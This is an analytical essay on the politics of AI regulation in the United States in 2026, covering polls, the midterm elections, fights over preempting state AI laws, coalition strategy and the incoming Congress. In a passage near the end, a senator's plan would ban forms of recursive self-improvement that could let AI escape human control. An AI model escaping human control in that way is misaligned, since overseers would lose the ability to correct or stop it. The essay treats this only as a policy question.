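Neither party clearly gained from the new attention. In a New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, noted that this was the only subject in the poll on which Republicans led. They were 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Pollsters differ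 in whom they ask and how, so the two results do not show that voters changed sides in a week. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

Voters could not yet guess from a bill's subject alone which party was behind it when the subject was AI. They can do this when an issue is closely associated with one party, as health care has long been with Democrats.

### Whether the pattern is American

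In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what people in seven countries, including the United States, China, India and Germany, want from AI rules. In December 2025, 14,239 respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

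People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly 56% to 44%. That gap was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

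Respondents' position on the left or right made no difference to the kind of regulation they preferred. But only a seventh of the sample was American, so the average could have hidden a partisan gap in the United States. Party did matter in the earlier comparison of German and American attitudes to intervening in AI output.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents, defined as those with high incomes, a good education and a professional or managerial job, with everyone else. The elite group preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other people did. This weakens the claim that the elite wants to impose AI safety on the public. Critics such as Shyam Sankar could reply that they meant a few dozen donors and researchers, not well-paid professionals in general. But if ordinary people want safety more than the well-off do, then those donors and researchers agree with the majority,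 whatever their motives.

Politicians' speeches follow party lines more closely than voters' answers do. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find 5,317 about AI and work. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55% were investment in AI or help with adopting it, and 22% were regulation or restriction.

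Radical-left parties called AI a threat to workers in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view. Liberal, conservative and radical-right parties mostly called it an opportunity, even though workers at risk of losing their jobs to machines are more likely to vote for the radical right. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right politicians find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about protecting workers.

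So neither enthusiasm for AI on the right nor the argument about falling behind other countries is unique to the United States. Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley look like the exceptions, since they are nationalists who treat AI as a threat to working people. Chueri and Törnberg would have missed Hawley's speeches in any case, because he is a senator and in two-chamber parliaments they studied only the lower house.

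The study also found that governing parties were more optimistic about AI than opposition parties, even after allowing for ideology. Some of the Trump administration's enthusiasm may therefore come from being in office. The study covers jobs, not catastrophic risk, so it cannot show whether politicians elsewhere describe AI safety as a hoax or blame it on effective altruists.

### The midterm elections

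The November 2026 elections should have been a better test than any poll, because voters had to choose between real candidates. In an NBC exit poll quoted by Gage, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision.

That is much higher than the 21% who had put AI among their top five issues a month earlier, but the two questions are quite different. The earlier question limited people to five issues, while voters in the exit poll could call AI a major factor and say the same of inflation, health care and immigration. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it counted people angry about electricity bills together with people frightened of superintelligence.

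The results in races where AI groups spent money look decisive at first. Leading the Future, the network funded by technology investors, chose three competitive general-election races and lost them all. The two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent money against ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. (Populists count eleven victories, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.)

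But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and nine of those ten losing candidates were Republicans, as were all three of Leading the Future's losing candidates. The Public First network, which Anthropic helps fund, supported candidates of both parties who favoured safety rules. Of those Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, those Republicans should have done better.

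In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Knowing only the candidates' parties would have been enough to predict nearly all of these results, whereas a prediction based only on their AI donors would have been wrong in Florida.

To find the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare similar candidates. Suppose that Republicans in close districts did eight points worse than in 2024. If those the AI groups attacked did no worse than that, the attacks probably had no effect. If they did ten points worse, the attacks might explain the extra two points, though the groups may also have picked opponents who were already in trouble. The most interesting result is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat on Guardrails Alliance's list, because a Democratic wave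 cannot explain it, though many things besides AI could have decided the race.

Ballot measures are easier to interpret because they have no party label. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40 of them. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents had presumably organised where they expected to win, but the results still suggest anger well beyond one party. People were mostly angry about the cost of electricity and the use of land and water, so the votes don't show whether they think companies should test if their models could help someone make biological weapons.

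### Saunders's argument that existing divisions will absorb AI

Saunders expected something like this mixture. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would not create new political camps but would "activate familiar ones", as trade and immigration had done. In later essays, he says he thinks AI has opened a new split inside both parties among politicians, donors and policy staff, while voters are fitting the issue into their existing loyalties.

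He divides leaders into four groups by party and position on AI. Among Democrats, he lists Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren as opposed and Reid Hoffman and Gavin Newsom as in favour. Among Republicans, he lists Hawley and Bannon as opposed and Andreessen, Peter Thiel and JD Vance as in favour.

The map is useful for following the quarrel between populists and investors, but it does not fit AI safety very well because it does not separate whether someone likes AI from whether they want it regulated for catastrophic risk. Saunders puts Alex Bores among the supporters of AI, yet Bores sponsored New York's safety law and the industry's network spent millions against him. Newsom is in the same group, and he vetoed one safety bill and signed another. Most safety researchers at AI companies say roughly that they want AI to succeed and also want the government to test it.

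The economist Arnold Kling doubted that AI divided voters at all. In *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, he argued that opposition to AI was simply joining opposition to Trump and to immigration enforcement among the causes of the Democratic left, while most Republicans did not care much either way. He predicted that anyone who praised AI at the 2028 Democratic convention would be "booed out of the hall".

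Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, agrees with Kling about voters. He cites polling from spring 2026 in which about 20% of Democrats had a favourable view of AI and 56% an unfavourable one, while Republicans were evenly divided at 33% each. He thinks many Democrats feel that AI threatens the value of a college degree, and that others dislike it because they associate it with Elon Musk and Thiel. He admits that the explanation about degrees is complicated by age, since younger Democrats, who have most to lose if their degrees become worthless, are slightly friendlier to AI than older ones.

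Borwein and colleagues found some evidence that AI is being absorbed into existing party politics. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI, and found that beliefs already split along party lines. Those who saw AI as a threat were more likely to want policies that delay job losses than policies that help workers adapt.

The polls taken after September fit half of the argument. Opinions of Trump's AI policy now largely follow party loyalty, with 86% of Democrats disapproving but only 18% of Republicans. But majorities in both parties want more regulation, so opinion on that question has not split along party lines. If anything, party loyalty has so far done more to turn Democrats against AI than to turn Republicans against AI safety.

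Saunders describes two ways the split among leaders could reach voters. Unemployment might rise by about two points, with a clear story that AI was to blame, which would harden opposition among Democrats. Or anger about data centres might keep spreading, which he expects to happen first on the right. He points to Festus, Missouri, where voters threw out half the city council over a data centre.

He says he would be proved wrong if one of these events happened and voters still did not divide over AI within an election or two. That would mean the dispute had only ever been among donors. The ballot measures of November 2026 suggest that the revolt over data centres is well under way, so the elections of 2028 and 2030 should show whether he was right.

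## What this means for coalitions that support oversight

In autumn 2026, majorities in both parties told pollsters that they wanted more regulation of AI. But to get laws passed and inspectors paid, supporters of oversight also need a coalition of legislators, officials and campaigners, many of whom distrust each other.

### What makes a coalition durable

A coalition for AI oversight is durable if it meets three tests:

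- Its members agree on a remedy as well as a danger.
- The rules it wins survive when the other party takes power.
- Enforcement of those rules stays funded.

People who agree about a danger can still disagree about what to do, and that disagreement is easy to miss. Two senators who both fear that a model will help someone start an epidemic will give similar speeches. But they will vote against each other's bills if one wants a federal laboratory to test every leading model and the other only wants victims to be able to sue.

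Supporters of AI oversight don't need to share a philosophy, however. A pastor and an atheist psychiatrist can support the same rule about chatbots and children without agreeing about God. Laffin (2026) overstates how much agreement a coalition needs. *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to* argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality the country has lost, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small.

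Oversight that rests only on executive orders may not survive a change of party. An order can only direct how officials use powers they already have, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. President Biden's order on AI lasted 448 days, and a new president could cancel President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing in January 2029. Repealing a statute is harder because it normally takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's agreement. Orders are still useful because they take effect fast, and officials who test models under them gain experience that lawmakers can draw on later.

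Rules can also remain in law after the funding to carry them out ends. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members technical advice, then stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans won both houses. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, which has had no staff for three decades.

### The vote against the moratorium

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senators then tied it to federal broadband money. The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

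Governors of both parties criticised the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation for weeks, according to AP's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes, lost jobs and states' rights as the reasons Republican opponents in the Senate gave. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a weaker version with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned it and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour voting session.

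The vote count makes the coalition look bigger than it was. Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. The result also shows how much easier it is to block a law than to pass one. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 legislators, 35 care about protecting children from chatbots, 30 about discrimination in hiring and 25 about catastrophic risks. A moratorium would threaten all three kinds of state law, so 90 legislators vote against it. A bill requiring tests of models for catastrophic risks starts with 25 votes, and its sponsors must bargain for 26 more.

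The coalition against overriding state laws has had to defend its victory repeatedly.

| Date | Attempt to override or discourage state AI laws | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress circulate new preemption language | No statute |
| December 2025 | Trump's Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to sue states and denies some broadband money to those with "onerous" AI laws | In force |
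| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The Frontier Act would bar new state duties on developers in three areas | A sponsor is rewriting it |

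Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covers the second attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) covers the reaction to the June draft. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote that draft, had agreed on a remedy across party lines, but few of the people whose support they needed agreed with it. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates also objected.

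State laws have so far lasted better than federal orders. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. But an administration can pressure a state to change its law without winning a vote in Congress. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

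### Signing a statement and sharing a stage

In October 2025, Steve Bannon signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied. The list of signatories did not tie the cause to either party, since it also included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

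The 2023 extinction statement called only for AI risk to be a priority, whereas this one called for a ban. Anyone drafting a ban has to define superintelligence, find a way to detect people building it, and decide who may punish them. The signatories did not have to resolve these questions, and signing had few drawbacks for most of them. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote a ban into a bill a year later, they had to include sweeping government powers over advanced computing, which libertarians immediately attacked.

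Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other in Washington on 15 September 2026, at an event the institute called the Pro-Human Assembly. Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk", and both accused a few billionaires of making decisions that belonged to everyone. But Sanders wanted legislation, while Bannon wanted Trump to take executive action because any law would be "enormously complicated and take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

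Bannon was right that legislation, which Sanders wanted, would take longer, and it also needed Republican votes. But executive action would last only until a president disliked it, and Trump had called fears about AI a hoax the day before the event. A law would be much harder to undo. Bannon and Sanders could in principle have supported both, with an order as a temporary measure while Congress wrote the law.

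Sanders and Bannon were further apart on China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes Sanders asking Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, and Bannon demanding that the United States "quarantine" its AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. These policies are less contradictory than they sound, since the United States restricted exports to the Soviet Union for decades while signing arms treaties with it. But an AI treaty would require each country to let the other check its computing centres, and Bannon's supporters may not accept Chinese inspectors in the United States.

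### Choosing a strategy

People who want oversight disagree about how to turn this shared alarm into law. Some would campaign against corporate power, as Sanders does. One argument for this approach is that some harms move people to act more than others. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act on each. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index and human extinction scored 14. Another argument is that a company's lobbyists have most influence when nobody else is paying attention, so a noisy campaign takes away some of that influence.

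A campaign that stops a data centre does not get any AI model tested. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published in February 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned against seeking easy wins by allying with industries afraid of losing jobs or environmentalists who oppose data centres. He thought safety advocates would be blamed whenever their allies' laws went wrong. The populist groups of 2026 also spent almost all their money against Republicans, so any law they won might last only as long as a Democratic majority.

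Leicht thought a major party's support could help a policy, because supporters can pass it when the party next wins and opponents rarely manage to repeal everything later. He thought AI safety had missed this benefit because it was too marginal for Democrats to enact, yet it was still "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation". He saw little hope that Democrats would make it a priority in 2026 or 2028. That assessment was soon out of date. In a letter to the rivals for Senate majority leader on 19 November 2026, the Colorado Democrat Hickenlooper (2026) named AI safety as one of the party's three priorities, with affordability and accountability.

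A second group prefers quiet work on narrow rules. Commentators use the name "Secret Congress" for the many bipartisan bills that pass because the public isn't watching. The sponsor of Idaho's law on court software took the same approach by dropping the argument about racial bias. Leicht objects that only cheap policies pass this way. If a rule is expensive or sounds like the other party's idea, someone can win votes by publicizing it. A duty to report serious incidents might pass quietly, but a limit on training larger models would not.

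Coalitions can also work too quietly. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg 2026) calls this a "consequential mistake" and argues that the new Senate should work in public. Schumer's meetings led to a list of priorities in 2024 but no general safety law. Secrecy was probably not the main reason, since most bills fail in Congress, but senators who had argued for a rule in public would have found it harder to abandon. In any case, by late 2026 too many voters were paying attention to AI for a large bill to pass unnoticed.

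Child protection and national security give conservatives their own reasons to support oversight. When the Senate voted in July 2025, Congress had passed a significant AI law on only one subject, sexually explicit deepfakes, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Britain's experience is also encouraging. A Conservative government passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the Labour government elected the next year kept and tightened it, despite a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures.

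Leicht doubted that new words would be enough. He imagined a "head of AI security" taking Congress the same proposals he had made as head of AI safety. Legislators would recognise him and ask what had changed, and he would need a better answer than that security appeals to Republicans. Leicht wrote that support from both parties "has to be bought", meaning that advocates must give up some of what they want. For example, they might drop limits on open-weight models to win votes for testing.

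Each framing also changes the law that results. A bill about children may regulate companion chatbots and leave out weapons tests. A national security framing brings money and attention to weapons, but it also brings secrecy. For example, the Trump administration's threshold for "covered frontier models" is classified, so outsiders can't see where it is set. Legislators could avoid some of this secrecy by requiring public summaries of classified tests.

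Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to choose plans that increase their own influence, such as raising large sums, taking jobs in government and gaining a say inside AI companies. He was not accusing them of greed, but he argued that other people notice this tendency and resist it whatever the motives. Ngo recommended work that would look legitimate to outsiders, such as informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much power. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI, because the dangers would become obvious to competent people.

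Ngo's argument predicted the backlash of September 2026 rather well, since Trump's officials attacked effective altruists' money, jobs and connections more than their evidence. That argument supports finding leaders outside the movement, which the AI Frontiers essay on the movement's ties to the industry also urged. Pastors, nurses, retired officers and union members can speak about AI to people who would not trust an Oxford philosopher.

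New leaders may still need the old donors, and a reporter can easily discover this. Leicht also proposed a more varied field, which he thought could take more risks and be less vulnerable. In his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he describes this as the point of his essay "Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch". A group that campaigns against billionaires and a group that drafts audit rules with Republicans could both be useful, provided each can disown the other. Opponents will try to treat them as one movement, but separate funding and public disagreements would make that harder.

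This division of work looks better than any one strategy. Public anger can make legislators take up a bill, and narrow drafting gives the other party something it can accept. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* also recommended writing proposals before political interest returned, so that legislators would have a text ready after an incident. Interest did return in the weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

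### What climate politics suggests

Safety advocates often fear that AI will become as polarized as climate change, which divides American politicians more sharply than almost any other subject. American University's *Dana Fisher, Up and Down With… Polarisation?* describes two explanations for that division. On the "intrinsic" view, opinions on climate have become part of people's political identity, and the two sides keep moving apart. On the "instrumental" view, politicians stir up the disagreement when doing so is useful to them, so the division rises and falls.

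Fisher, a sociologist, and her co-authors examined material from Congress and media coverage in North Carolina, Ohio, Nevada and Florida from 2013 to 2017. Polarisation rose and fell over the period, often as different people joined or left the debate. US elections and policy battles affected it more than outside events such as natural disasters and international talks. The researchers concluded that this fits the instrumental view.

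If hostility to AI safety is becoming an identity, we would expect Republican leaders to grow steadily more hostile whatever happens in Washington. If it is a tactic, attacks should increase around elections and major bills and fade afterwards. Trump's softer tone after September 2026 fits a tactic better, but one politician's behavior over two months is weak evidence.

If the instrumental view is right, sponsors of a safety bill should expect fewer attacks in early 2027 than during the presidential primaries. They should also not count on an accident to unite the parties, since disasters changed the climate debate less than elections did. Leicht worried that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", so that the first event alarming enough to change politics might also be a catastrophe.

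The comparison has limits. By 2013 the parties had been arguing about climate for decades, so Fisher's group measured changes in disagreement that was already high. Four years is also too short to see an identity form slowly, and voters can come to identify with a position that their politicians first took as a tactic. The economics differ too. Limits on carbon affect anyone who drives or heats a house and threaten jobs in particular states, while rules for the most capable AI models directly affect a few companies. Some of those companies have asked for rules, which few oil companies did at a similar stage.

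### When people dislike the remedy

Policy disputes can also weaken agreement on facts through what psychologists call "solution aversion," a tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution. In a 2014 experiment, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Americans the same scientific prediction about rising temperatures, along with one of two policies to deal with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the prediction when the policy was government regulation, and 55% did when it relied on the free market.

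Campbell and Adrienne Kafka have since extended the idea to what people think is important. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* summarises their account. When people keep hearing about a problem alongside one side's solution, the problem starts to seem less important to the other side, while people who love the solution insist that the problem is urgent.

Applied to AI, this predicts that a libertarian will take loss of control less seriously if she always hears about it from people who want a licensing agency, and that someone who already wants to break up large technology companies will find warnings about AI unusually convincing. A researcher could test both predictions by giving all participants the same evidence about a dangerous model and randomly varying whether the proposed remedy is a federal licence, the right to sue or a ban.

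Existing polls suggest that solution aversion is far from complete. In the September 2026 Politico poll, 63% saw a danger to humanity. If half opposed slowing AI down, at least 13% must have seen the danger and still rejected that remedy. Similarly, state legislators in both parties worried about AI in 2021, but the parties disagreed about regulation. Neither group had yet heard years of argument linking the danger to one remedy, though, so solution aversion may grow as that argument is repeated.

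Kafka and Campbell advise offering several solutions, so that people who reject one don't have to reject the whole issue. This is good advice for persuading people, and AI has more remedies to choose from than many issues do. For example, a libertarian can support liability, while a nationalist can support tests by the military. But legislators eventually have to vote on one text, so a coalition that promises each member a different solution only postpones the disagreement.

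### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of both houses, and of the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. They still cannot make law on their own. With 56 senators, the most expected in Hickenlooper's letter, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto. Overriding a veto in the House takes 290 votes if everyone votes. Democrats held 215 seats there after the 2024 election and then gained more than 40, so they would need about 30 Republicans. Londoño sees the threat of a veto as a reason to keep any new rules light.

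Politicians agree on a remedy more than the speeches suggest. Hickenlooper wants outside evaluation of AI companies' models, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, would make it mandatory (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Outside evaluation was also in the Frontier Act, which has a sponsor from each party, and even in Anthropic's leaked draft. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker in 2026, said in September that guardrails might be necessary, but he ruled out a moratorium on AI development. A law on independent testing therefore has a reasonable chance of attracting votes from both parties.

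There is less agreement on recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen would prohibit forms of it that could let AI escape human control, and Hickenlooper would "consider" a ban. A sponsor who insisted on including a ban in the testing law would probably lose the Republican votes needed to pass it.

Party branding could also lose Republican votes. Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI that would keep a "constant spotlight" on the subject and position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". He calls the next two years an "audition" for the presidential election. The letter is a sensible way to get his own leaders to act, but a Republican who votes for the bill would then be helping Democrats win that election. Democrats might even come to prefer a veto they can campaign against to a law that Trump signs. Van Hollen's plan for a bipartisan joint committee is safer in this respect. A law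 Trump signed would also be difficult for later Republicans to disown.

How long a federal law lasts depends partly on what it does to state laws. In its original form, the Frontier Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep other state rules, including those that protect minors. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a switch to "floor preemption", under which states could keep rules more protective than the federal ones. The industry has argued for a single national standard, and its trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

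A federal floor gives better protection against a change of party, because California could still enforce its law if a president stopped enforcing the federal one. But if, for example, a state requires companies to publish incident reports within 15 days and the federal law requires confidential reports within 72 hours, a court would have to decide which is more protective. Republicans may demand a single standard in return for their votes. Trahan and Obernolte could then offer one on the condition that states regain their powers if the federal government fails to license evaluators or publish their findings on time.

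Funding will be the hardest part of oversight to protect. The Senate can pass some budget measures with 51 votes, so a majority can cut off an agency's funds without the 60 votes normally needed to repeal its powers. The 2025 budget bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Senators had taken the AI moratorium out of that bill, but they left in a provision that cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's maximum funding by almost half. Congress had designed the bureau to draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on yearly budget votes.

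Funding oversight through fees on the largest developers would help, since a legislator who abolishes a fee cannot claim to be saving taxpayers money. A 0.1% fee on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year for inspectors. The fees would also make inspectors depend on the companies' success, so Congress should set the rate and not let companies choose who tests them. State attorneys general and private lawsuits could provide enforcement that no single budget vote can stop.

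Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. The new majority could do this quickly, since the law creating the office still exists and Congress would only need to fund it. A later majority could cut the funding, as one did in 1995, unless enough Republicans have come to rely on the office's advice by then.
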